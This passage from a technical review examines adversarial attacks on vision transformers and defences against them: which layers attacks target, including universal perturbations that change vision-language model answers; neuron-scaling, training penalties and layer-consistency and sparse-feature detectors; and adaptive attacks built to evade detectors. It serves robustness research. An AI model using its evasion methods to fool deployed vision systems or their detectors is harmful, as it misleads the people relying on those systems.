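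The early gain also depends on the image. It rises from 0.60 on clean images to between 0.74 and 0.92 on corrupted ones, while the late gain falls slightly. Cha and colleagues suggest that attention becomes more sensitive on images unlike the training data, but they stress that the mathematics shows only that this can happen, not that attention is the cause. Attacked images might raise the early gain too, but the experiment did not include any.

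### Does removing tokens later preserve accuracy?

A real token-reduction method removes tokens at many layers, and the effects interact. Cha and colleagues therefore compared three ways of distributing the removals over the layers at nearly equal compute. In the late version, the number of tokens removed grows with the square of a layer's position, and the early version is its mirror image. The accuracy figures below are averages over 15 kinds of strong corruption, with 50,000 images for each:

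| Where DeiT-S loses tokens (with ToMe) | Tokens removed | Compute (billion operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 4.25 | 39.4% |
| Mostly early | 60 | 3.29 | 37.1% |
| Equally at every layer | 96 | 3.20 | 38.0% |
| Mostly late | 192 | 3.15 | 39.2% |

The early version removes the fewest tokens and uses slightly more compute than the other two, yet it has the lowest accuracy. The late version removes twice as many tokens as the equal version, but its accuracy is only 0.2 points below the intact model's. Equal removal changes 8.5% of the intact model's correct predictions to incorrect ones, compared with 3.9% for late removal.

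The depth at which tokens were removed mattered more than which tokens ToMe merged. For each corrupted image, Cha and colleagues also made ToMe merge the tokens it would have merged in the clean version. With equal removal at every layer, this raised accuracy from 38.0% to 38.8%, still below the 39.2% from removing tokens later.

Late removal also beat equal removal with all five reduction methods and on nine models, where the gain with ToMe was 1.1 to 1.8 points. On clean images, the gain for DeiT-S was only 0.3 points. A separate method, DiffRate, uses labelled images to search for the best number of tokens to remove at each layer. It arrived at a similar pattern, with 57% of the removals in the last three layers of DeiT-S and 69% in those of the larger DeiT-B.

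Two checks address the concern that late removal looks harmless only because the classifier uses the class token. First, Cha and colleagues stopped removing tokens at layer 11, where removal does no harm. The advantage of late removal over equal removal in DeiT-S barely changed, from 1.17 points to 1.15. Second, they tested two models that predict from the average of all patch tokens, so changes at the last layer do affect the output. Late removal still did better under all 15 corruptions, by an average of 1.3 points on ViT-B and 1.2 on ViT-L.

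These checks make it unlikely that late removal helps only because of the class token, but late merges may still do less harm because the tokens are more alike by then. Because the checks concern accuracy, measuring the gain from noise in the average-pooling models would better test whether disturbances grow through the layers.

None of these disturbances is adversarial. The noise has random directions, the removal methods are designed to preserve the prediction, and the corruptions imitate poor photographs. Random noise shows how strongly the network responds on average, while an attack is a search for directions with an unusually strong response. The gain along those directions could peak at a different depth than it does for random noise.

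### Which layer should an attack target?

*Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared possible targets for an attack on vision-language models. These models pass an image through a vision transformer (the vision encoder) and give the resulting tokens to a language model. The attacks added the same pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image, with a budget of 16/255.

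Each perturbation aimed to change one component of the encoder's attention modules: the queries, the keys, the values or the attention weights. It did so in the early, middle or late third of the layers, or in all of them. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer became sufficiently different in meaning from its answer to the clean image. For the value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes between tokens, the success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures were:

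| Layers whose value vectors the attack targeted | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

Attacking the middle layers worked best in all three models, but their lead over the next-best group ranged from 28 points in LLaVA-1.5 to only 4 in Qwen2.5-VL. Some answers would also count as successes without any attack, because the models sample their answers at random. In the paper's main experiments, which used a similarity threshold of 0.9, two answers to the same clean image differed enough to count as a success in 9% of cases for LLaVA-1.5 and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL.

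Kim and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the language model's internal states for clean and attacked images, at the last token before it starts to answer. In LLaVA-1.5, attacking the value vectors in the middle layers lowered this similarity to 0.41, compared with 0.85 for the early layers and 0.92 for the late ones. The differences between depths were much smaller in the other models. In Qwen2.5-VL, on questions about images, attacking the late value vectors lowered the similarity slightly more than attacking the middle ones, to 0.924 rather than 0.930.

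The paper states that the middle layers are the most vulnerable for every attention component, but its results include exceptions. In LLaVA-1.5, attacks on keys succeeded in 81% of cases in the early layers, compared with 48% in the middle layers. For queries, the rates were 61% and 36%. The evidence that the middle layers are the most vulnerable is strongest for value vectors and attention weights.

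"Middle" is also approximate. When Kim and colleagues targeted a smaller group of layers at different depths in the encoder, the middle-to-late layers had the strongest effect. They settled on layers 14 to 17 of the 24-layer CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, which correspond roughly to layers 7 and 8 in a 12-layer model.

A large change in these layers' value vectors may have built up much earlier, because each layer's value vectors are a linear function of the normalised tokens that enter it. The perturbation's effects also continue past the targeted layers. After an attack on layers 14 to 17 of CLIP, the value vectors in layer 23 showed nearly the same pattern regardless of the image, so the attack had apparently replaced much of the information about the individual image.

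### Why the best target depends on what reads the representation

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for DINOv2 ViT-S, a small vision transformer trained without labels. Attacks on the last layer worked best, and attacks on the middle layers worked worst. The paper says last-layer attacks worked well because the classification and segmentation heads take that layer's tokens as input. It doesn't explain why attacks on the middle layers did poorly.

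An attacker with unlimited computing power would do best to optimise the final result directly, because the search would cover every allowed perturbation. A middle-layer target can do more damage than a last-layer one only if the search is imperfect or the last layer doesn't match what the attacker ultimately wants to change. In DINOv2, the last-layer tokens are exactly what the heads use, so they are a close match. In a vision-language model, a language model sits between the encoder and the answer, so a large change in the encoder's last layer need not change the answer.

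The damage also depends on the search for the perturbation. The attacks on all layers included the middle value vectors in their objective, but they were the least successful attacks in all three models. Averaging over every layer apparently led the search to perturbations that changed something less important. Kim and colleagues conclude that early and late layers are more robust and dilute the effect. But a low success rate could mean either that the perturbation failed to move a layer or that it moved the layer without affecting the answer. Knowing how far each attack moved its own target would separate these two kinds of robustness.

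Kim and colleagues also compared their attack with existing ones that target the encoder's final embedding. They adapted these to use a single pattern for all images:

| Target | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle value vectors | 96.1% | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| Final image embedding | 26.9% | 23.3% | 78.8% |
| Match between image and text embeddings | 29.9% | 62.9% | Not tested |

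Part of the large gap on LLaVA-1.5 may come from which token the attack targets. The model's encoder supplies 576 visual tokens, one for each image patch. CLIP compares text with an embedding from the class token, so an attack on that embedding may not disturb the patch tokens much. A fairer test of depth would attack the final patch tokens that the language model receives.

The two studies also used perturbations of different sizes. The DINOv2 attacks had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which corresponds to an average change of about 2.6 grey levels. Kim and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels for every value. A universal pattern must work on many images, which could favour features that images share at middle depth. Testing both readouts on one encoder, with the same kind of attack and the same size limit, would show which of these differences matters.

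### Do early disturbances fade?

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) found that changes to one feature, the distance between the camera and the surface shown in each image patch, fade quickly when they enter near the start of ViT-B/16. This seems to conflict with the heavy damage that early disturbances do in DeiT-S. For every layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to predict this distance from the patch's token. The probe's weights define a unit vector $\hat w$, the direction along which the predicted distance changes.

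The experiment used 20 pairs of images with very different distances. At one layer, Sanghavi replaced the part of each token that lies along $\hat w$ with the corresponding part from the other image:

$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{other}} - h)\cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

Everything at right angles to $\hat w$ stayed the same. The probes at later layers then showed how much of the shift in predicted distance was left. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the averages were:

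| Replacement made after | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Layer 4 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Layer 7 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| Layer 10 | 48% | | | 48% |

Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes the distance at every layer, overwriting early changes and preserving changes made in the middle layers for longer. If this also holds for other features, an attack that changes a feature early could lose most of its effect before the output.

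The advantage of the middle layers is less clear over a longer stretch. Averaged over all the remaining layers, about 63% of the effect survives each layer after a replacement at layer 0, compared with 66% after one at layer 4 and 65% after one at layer 7. The replacement at layer 0 loses most of its effect in the first step, but about 74% survives each layer after that, so the early feature isn't especially short-lived once it has passed through layer 1.

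That first drop could also occur without the disturbance shrinking. Each layer has its own probe, and neighbouring probes may measure different directions. If the directions differ by 83°, the second probe measures only 12% of a change along the first probe's direction, even if the residual stream has carried the whole change forward. The layer may also have turned the change into a difference in other features. Measuring the full length of the difference after each layer would show whether the disturbance shrinks.

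Removing the probe's direction from the tokens after layer 7 raised the error in predicted distance by 83%, whereas removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. This contrast is partly built in, because the experiment removed exactly what the probe reads. Sanghavi acknowledges that the result doesn't show that the model uses distance to classify images. Showing that would require measuring how the removal affects the class scores.

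Sanghavi's result therefore does not contradict the DeiT-S results. Cha and colleagues disturbed all directions at once and measured everything that reached the class token, whereas Sanghavi changed one direction and measured a single feature in the patch tokens. An early change could disappear from the distance reading and still alter the class token through other features. Even in DeiT-S, random noise from the early layers shrank in relative terms, though less than noise from later layers.

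Sanghavi's most persistent changes occur at about the same relative depth as the CLIP layers that Kim and colleagues attacked. An attacker might benefit from changing features that the network has largely settled on and no longer recomputes. The match could also be a coincidence, since the models and measurements differ and the persistence result concerns only one feature.

### How the answers fit together

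| Question | Answer | Evidence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do clean and attacked representations differ most? | Layers 9–11 | Feature-matching attack on 500 images | ViT-B/16 |
| Where does a single disturbance change the output most? | The first layers | Token removal and random noise on 1,024 images | DeiT-S |
| Where does a change to one feature last longest over the next layer? | After layer 7, among the four reported here | Replaced distance direction in 20 image pairs | ViT-B/16 |
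| Which layer is the best target if a language model reads the tokens? | Middle to late | Universal perturbations | Encoders of three vision-language models |
| Which layer is the best target if simple heads read the tokens? | The last layer | Attacks on each layer's tokens at equal image quality | DINOv2 ViT-S |

The best place for a repair is a separate question, because a repair must remove the disturbance without damaging the information around it.

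The most useful missing measurement is how much later layers amplify an adversarial difference added at each depth. Researchers could record the difference between the clean and attacked runs of one model at every layer, rescale each difference to the same relative size, such as 1%, and add it to the clean run at the layer it came from. Without rescaling, the difference would reproduce the attacked output from any layer. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show at which depths the network responds more strongly to an attack than to noise.

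## Can the growth be stopped, and at which layer?

Defences can limit a perturbation's effect, but it is unclear whether any can stop its growth at one layer. Islam and colleagues scaled down selected neurons in layer 0 of ViT-B/16, which restored most of the accuracy lost to attacks. Doing the same only in the last layers barely helped. However, they report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Training on attacked images gives less impressive results, but these were measured under attacks on the trained model itself. Detectors flag attacked images using the traces that the growth leaves in the layers, but do not reduce the growth.

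### Scaling down selected neurons

NeuroShield-ViT, the defence by Islam and colleagues, works on a trained network without retraining it. They first use pairs of clean and attacked images to find the adversarial neurons, which they define as those on the top 0.5% list for the attacked image but not for the clean one. Then, when the network classifies any image, attacked or not, the defence multiplies the activations of all these neurons by a coefficient, which is 0.1 in the main experiments.

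Those experiments used 50 pairs to choose the neurons and 200 test images per dataset. The results below are for 100 ImageNet classes, with the accuracy before and after treatment:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | Feature matching | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 88.0% → 85.7% | 68.0% → 72.3% | 0% → 71.6% | 11.7% → 71.3% |
| DeiT-B | 79.0% → 72.7% | 68.0% → 68.0% | 2.4% → 64.3% | 10.0% → 52.3% |
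| DeiT-S | 84.7% → 78.1% | 62.0% → 62.0% | 0% → 62.7% | 6.2% → 60.4% |
| ViT-S | 81.5% → 71.0% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 0% → 24.0% | 1.0% → 33.0% |

With 200 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gains against feature matching and PGD are far too large to be due to chance. The neurons also don't seem specific to certain classes. When Islam and colleagues chose them using Imagenette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes, and tested on the 100 classes, ViT-B still reached 71.0% under feature matching and 60.0% under PGD.

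A repair also has to leave enough useful information intact. They varied the number of pairs, the share of neurons taken from each list and the coefficient. The accuracies below are evidently for attacked images, since the mildest treatment gives the lowest value:

| Pairs used | Share of neurons per list | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 0.5% | 65% | 54% | 16% |
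| 10 | Top 2% | 67% | 68% | 45% |
| 200 | Top 0.5% | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | Top 2% | 28% | 45% | 74% |

Switching neurons off completely works best when the defence treats only a few. When it treats many, switching them all off removes too much, and halving their activations works better.

### Why does treating layer 0 work?

To find out which layers matter, Islam and colleagues treated progressively more layers, starting from either end of the network. When they worked backward from the last layer, accuracy stayed near zero until they reached about layer 3. Treating layer 0 alone already gave high accuracy, and adding the layers after it changed little. So treating layer 0 is sufficient but not necessary, since treating layers 3 to 11 also helped a good deal.

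They conclude that early treatment stops the perturbation before it can grow. This fits the noise experiments on DeiT-S, where disturbances in early layers changed the output most. Late treatment probably fails because scaling down a module's output in layer 10 does not remove the differences that earlier layers have already added to the residual stream.

But another explanation doesn't require the chosen neurons to be special. An optimised perturbation is fitted to one particular network. Changing layer 0 alters the input to every later layer, so the perturbation may no longer fit, whereas changing layer 10 leaves most of the computation unchanged. If so, scaling down the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0 might work nearly as well, but Islam and colleagues report no such control.

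Randomised smoothing, one of the baselines compared with NeuroShield-ViT, adds Gaussian noise to the image and uses no information about neurons. It raised accuracy under the feature-matching attack from 0% to 45.8%, almost two thirds of the accuracy NeuroShield-ViT achieved. Much of the recovery may therefore come from disrupting a finely tuned pattern, however that is done.

The FGSM results point the same way. FGSM takes only one step, so it fits its perturbation less closely to the network, and scaling down neurons hardly helped against it. On Imagenette, this even reversed the order of the attacks on ViT-B:

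| ViT-B on Imagenette | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.6% | 15.6% | 0% |
| With NeuroShield-ViT | 60.0% | 72.3% | 77.8% |

With equal perturbation budgets, a 100-step attack on the defended network should normally do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. The 100-step attack did less, which suggests that the team computed the attacks on the undefended network or that the defended network had misleading gradients. The paper doesn't specify which network the attacks targeted, but it mentions misleading gradients as a possible reason for the FGSM results.

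Another reason to doubt the defense is that the defended model is a ViT-B/16 with slightly different weights. The treated neurons are a fixed set of outputs of linear maps in the attention module and the MLP, so multiplying them by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the weights and biases that produce them by 0.1. An attacker could run PGD on the defended model as on any other, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to resist.

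The comparison with adversarial training is inconclusive because Islam and colleagues trained on only the 200 calibration pairs for 20 epochs, which is far too little data for a fair comparison. They report 5.0% for adversarial training under feature matching and 27.5% under PGD. The PGD row for ImageNet also seems to contain a mistake. It lists 20.2% without a defence and 70.3% with NeuroShield-ViT as 100-step results, but these are the 20-step figures from their main results.

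### Attackers who know the defence

An attack computed on an undefended network looks for an image that this network misclassifies. It makes no attempt to get past a defence that was not part of the search, so its failure shows only that the defence stops images designed for something else. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its objective. Against a detector that gives suspicious images a high score $D$, the attacker can look for

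$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

where $J$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evading the detector gets. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Yun and colleagues compared several detectors under Orthogonal-PGD, which avoids choosing $\lambda$. They tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a convolutional network, as the classifier. They set the detectors to flag 5% of clean images by mistake, and counted a defence as successful if the system classified the attacked image correctly or flagged it.

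| Detector | Defended, budget 0.01 (2.6/255) | Defended, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' own | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six detectors stopped no attacks at the larger budget. The budget matters a lot, since DLA still defended 62.6% of the images at the smaller one. These results show why NeuroShield-ViT's 71.6% is not yet a measure of robustness, though they don't prove that the defense would fail.

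### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training avoids part of this problem because each training step attacks the network in its current state. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even for the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD. Strong attacks tend to follow the directions that the network stretches most, so this training should reduce that stretching.

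In *SpecFormer*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a ViT-B on the larger ImageNet-22k before training it on ImageNet. With ordinary training, it classified 79.1% of clean images correctly, but only 10.8% under a two-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, it classified 32.6% correctly under 20 steps and 32.4% under 100, which suggests that further steps of the same attack would not have done much more damage. However, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 60.8%.

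The robust accuracy is less than half of what NeuroShield-ViT seemed to achieve, but it applies to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and to a network trained to withstand attacks on itself. Refining the training method can add a little. Islam and colleagues put the average gain at 0.81% for blocking gradients through some attention modules during training and 1.15% for leaving the perturbation out of some patches.

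### Penalising large stretching factors

Instead of generating attacks, one can add a penalty to the training loss for weights that could amplify a change. This was the approach of Hu and colleagues, whose penalty covers the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, summed over all layers and heads:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell,h}\left[\sigma_{\max}^2(W^Q_{\ell,h}) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^K_{\ell,h}) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W^V_{\ell,h})\right]$$

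One step of the power method per training step estimates each singular value, which takes little compute. The results for ViT-B depend strongly on the attack, both with and without the penalty. For ordinary training, the budget was 2/255 with two steps of PGD, and for adversarial training it was 8/255 with 20 steps.

| Training and dataset | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 31.9% → 52.9% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
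| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | 78.2% → 85.7% | 14.1% → 27.5% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Ordinary, Imagenette | 98.4% → 99.8% | 52.6% → 58.4% | 11.6% → 20.0% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.7% → 87.2% | 52.7% → 52.6% | 48.3% → 48.8% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.2% → 54.9% | 30.2% → 27.7% | 26.1% → 22.8% |
| Adversarial, Imagenette | 91.4% → 89.8% | 67.4% → 64.8% | 64.4% → 62.0% |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy by 21 points under two-step PGD but by only 1.3 under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent gain came from testing with a weak attack. Combined with adversarial training, the penalty made ViT-B less robust on two of the three datasets. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 32.35% to 32.56%, a difference no larger than the standard error with 50,000 test images.

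When Yudin and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-100, it hardly changed the average norm of the whole network's Jacobian, so the penalty apparently did not limit the growth as intended. One possible reason is that other weights can compensate. If training halves a value matrix and doubles the output matrix that follows it, the attention module computes the same function, but the penalty on the value matrix falls to a quarter. The learned scale of the layer normalisation can offset smaller query and key matrices in the same way.

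Their own method, JaSMin, is the penalty that pushes attention towards either extreme. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights that token $i$ assigns, the basic version adds

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell,h}\; \max_i\; \log\big(p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is their upper bound on the norm of the softmax Jacobian. A second version divides this expression by its value for the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th largest weights, which favours spreading attention over at least $k$ tokens.

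JaSMin reduced the norm of the whole network's Jacobian, but the gains in robustness were small on both Imagenette and CIFAR-100. On Imagenette, accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with $k = 30$ and to 12.0% with $k = 70$, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 and 1.6 points, respectively.

A moderate reduction in growth isn't enough, as a rough calculation shows. In the tests by Lemarchant and colleagues, PGD changes of 0.3 grey levels lowered the accuracy of ViT-S/16 from 81% to 51%. To keep 51% accuracy at 8 grey levels, the network would have to become about 27 times less sensitive, to first order, without shrinking the margins between its class scores. JaSMin also acts only on attention, so the patch embedding and the MLPs can still amplify a change.

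### What training changes inside the network

Adversarial training might make a network more robust by reducing growth at every layer, by stopping it at one, or by leaving the difference between the clean and perturbed runs large but steering it into directions that the classifier ignores. Robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but measuring the difference at each layer before and after training would.

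In related experiments, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 separately on three levels of blur and three of noise, using 10,000 images each time, and tested the models on 1,000 new images. Fine-tuning on light or medium blur raised accuracy on heavily blurred images to 72.5% and 74.4%, respectively, close to the 75.3% reached by fine-tuning on heavy blur. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

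Models fine-tuned on blur did not cope better with noise, or vice versa. The network therefore seems to have learned to handle one kind of disturbance without reducing growth in other directions. The same could happen with adversarial training if the attacks used in training are too limited.

On average, the fine-tuned models ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer, but all models began with about the same probability for it. Those trained on the strongest corruption gained their advantage in the middle to late layers. Training may still have changed earlier layers more, because a change in layer 1 might not affect the final classifier's output until later layers have turned it into class information. Copying the fine-tuned weights into the original model one layer at a time could locate the change.

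### Detecting attacks from inconsistent layers

A system could also let a perturbation grow, then detect it and refuse to classify the image. At inference, a detector has no clean version of the image for comparison, so it can't measure growth directly. Yun and colleagues instead check whether the layers of a single run are consistent with one another.

Their recovery test uses small networks that reconstruct each earlier layer's representation $z_k$ from the last one, $z_L$. The researchers train these networks, $R_k$, only on clean images. For a new image, the reconstruction error is

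$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|^2$$

With $n$ reconstructed layers, the score is

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\log n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k(x)\Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The first factor is zero if the errors are equal and reaches $\log n$ if one layer accounts for nearly all of the error. The second measures the average size of the errors. In tests on ResNet-110, leaving out the second factor cost far more detection performance than leaving out the first, so the size of the errors mattered more than their concentration in a few layers.

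The recovery test would miss an attack that gave every layer the representation of another ordinary image, as would the CKA comparison by Lemarchant and colleagues.

A second test, the logit test, covers the class scores, which no later layer can help to reconstruct. It applies up to six slight image transformations, tuned to change the predictions for clean images as little as possible. For each transformation, it compares the change in the prediction with the change in the intermediate features. A prediction that changes a lot when the features hardly change is suspicious. The combined detector converts the scores from both tests to a common scale, squares them and adds them. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores count as suspicious too.

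For ViT-B/16, Yun and colleagues used 80 reconstruction networks, which together have about a third as many parameters as the ViT. They split the token table after each of the first 11 layers into six parts and used a separate network for each part. The other 14 networks cover vertical strips of the patch embedding. They compared the detector with LID, an older method based on distances between neighbouring representations. The figures give the chance that an attacked image scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

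| Dataset and attack (budget 0.03) | Combined detector | LID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 90.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 84.5% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 74.4% |

The detector works on a ViT, but it is less effective against PGD there than on ResNet-110, where it reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The ViT results cover only attackers who ignore the detector, because Yun and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on ResNet-110.

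There, with the system set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, an attack on the combined score at 8/255 left only 21–23% of images defended. Flagging 5% of images at random would have stopped about 5% of otherwise successful attacks, so the layers still provided some information. When each test was attacked directly at a setting that wrongly flags half of clean images, the recovery test defended 76% of images but the logit test defended only 46%, slightly worse than flagging at random. The recovery test, which is based on intermediate layers, was evidently much harder to evade.

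The gradients help to explain this. For 99.8% of the successful PGD examples, the pixel changes that would lower the recovery score partly opposed those that would make the misclassification more certain, so the attacker has to trade one against the other. This makes evasion harder but not impossible, as the low figures at a practical setting show.

The detector defended more than 93% of the images that the classifier had got right before the attack when it was combined with an adversarially trained classifier. Much of this is probably due to the classifier, since BEYOND, the competing detector, rose from 19% to 93% when paired with such a classifier, at a setting that wrongly flags a quarter of clean images. It is hard to tell how much either detector adds without a figure for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

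### Detecting attacks with sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for features that attacks tend to activate. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder inside the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, at most 64 of which are active for each token, and was trained on 500,000 samples that included no attacks.

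To select features, the method needs 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones. It gives each feature $i$ a score for every image:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\,\cdot\,\log\big(1 + \text{number of tokens where } a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big)$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at image token $t$. The score is high if the feature is very active at some token and present at many tokens. SAEgis then keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack. For a new image, it counts how many of them are active per token and raises an alarm if the count exceeds that of 98% of clean images. This threshold comes from 100 clean images, so it depends on their two or three highest counts, and the actual false alarm rate could differ noticeably from 2%.

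Reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images, so it was useless for detecting attacks. This agrees with the evidence from CLIP that attacks consist largely of ordinary features in unusual amounts. A detector that measures only activity outside the learned features would miss such attacks.

Of the nine positions compared in the experiments, the best were blocks 0 and 10 of the vision encoder and the layer that passes visual tokens to the language model. The researchers selected features using one kind of image and tested them on another, such as photographs and medical scans. In most of these tests, combining all three positions kept both precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) above 90%. A simpler method based on the full activation vectors fell to about 70% precision.

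Detecting unfamiliar attacks was harder. Features selected using an older attack and tested on two newer ones performed much worse at the layer before the language model, but block 0 still detected the new attacks well. An attack can therefore be detectable in the first block, even though the ViT's token vectors may still look almost unchanged there by cosine similarity. Early detection may generalise because different attacks alter the pixels in similar ways before their effects diverge deeper in the network. However, the newer attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the 256 features could add their activity to the attack's objective and search for a perturbation that keeps that activity low.

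## What does this mean for systems that rely on vision transformers?

Many systems use a vision transformer's representations rather than its labels. An image search engine stores one vector per picture and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest to the query's. A vision-language model passes the encoder's tokens to a language model. Such systems rely on similarity between representations matching similarity between pictures. An attack can break this match by giving two pictures that look the same very different representations, or two unrelated pictures nearly the same one.

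### When distance stops tracking likeness

Salman, Shams and Liu demonstrated both failures in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, using the feature-matching attack that Islam and colleagues later applied to ViT-B/16. They worked mainly with ImageBind, which classifies a picture by comparing its embedding, a final vector of 1,024 numbers, with the embeddings of texts. For each picture they attacked, they used an unrelated picture as the target.

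ImageBind then classified near-copies of cat photographs as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda or a zebra, depending on the target. It gave pictures of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower the same label as a photograph of a boy with a fish. The team had to multiply the pixel differences by 50 to make them visible. Even an image of random noise could take on the embedding of a chosen photograph.

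The attack also worked on three CLIP encoders, five other families of vision transformers and pictures from three datasets, which is good evidence that such images exist for many models. Salman, Shams and Liu report that it succeeded on every image they tried, but they illustrate this with examples and give no statistics on how much the pixels had to change. Their paper is therefore weak evidence about how large a change an average picture needs.

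The encoder's Jacobian has only 1,024 rows, so at least 149,504 independent directions in pixel space leave the embedding unchanged, to first order. The embedding responds only to the remaining directions, and to a few of those very strongly. Even a perfect encoder with 1,024 outputs would have this many unresponsive directions, and an encoder needs to ignore some changes, such as sensor noise. The paper attributes harmful overgeneralisation to these unresponsive directions, but the problem is that a tiny step along the responsive ones is enough to reach the embedding of an unrelated picture.

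Salman and colleagues also describe the sets of images with equal embeddings as piecewise linear, because they assume the network uses ReLU, a function made of two straight lines. Vision transformers normally use GELU, which is smooth, so this description can only be approximate for them.

Robust fine-tuning can bring embeddings closer to human judgement. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested encoders on which of two pictures is more like a third. CLIP and DINO encoders agreed with people more often after the fine-tuning, on both clean and attacked pictures.

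### One encoder, many tasks

Training a large encoder is expensive, so developers often take a public one, freeze its weights and add a small network, called a head, for each task. Let $f$ be the encoder and $g$ a head with Lipschitz constant $K$. If an attack brings the embedding of $x + \delta$ close to that of a target $x_t$, then

$$\|g(f(x+\delta)) - g(f(x_t))\| \le K\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_t)\|$$

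A close enough match between class tokens therefore carries over to every head that reads only the class token, even one the attacker has never seen. The guarantee doesn't cover heads that read other tokens. A segmentation head, which assigns each pixel to an object, needs the patch tokens, and these can still differ when the class tokens match.

An attack that only pushes the embedding away from its original position is not guaranteed to change the system's output. The output of a linear head with weights $W$ changes by $W(f(x+\delta) - f(x))$, which is zero if the difference between the embeddings lies in directions that $W$ maps to zero. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much harm such an attack does.

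Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues ran these experiments for *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They froze a DINOv2 ViT-S, trained heads for classification and segmentation, and compared attacks on the encoder's tokens with attacks on each head's output. The attacks changed pixels by about 2.6 grey levels on average. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

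| What the attack aimed to change | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Final class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Final patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Classification output | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation output | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Moving the patch tokens did nearly as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. Attacking the classifier's output also ruined segmentation, about as badly as moving the class token did. An attacker who cares about only one task may therefore disable others by accident. Attacking segmentation did less damage to classification, leaving 40.6% of the classifications correct.

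Image search also failed. Its mean average precision, which is high when the relevant pictures come first in the results, fell from 82.1% to 0.6% on the easiest queries. CLIP, which classifies pictures by comparing them with class names, fell from 56% to 0.03% accuracy on an ImageNet test set.

The team also attacked PaliGemma, a vision-language model that combines the SigLIP encoder with a language model. The attack used only SigLIP. In one example, PaliGemma gave a picture of three dogs near a fire hydrant a caption about a cat eating a dead mouse.

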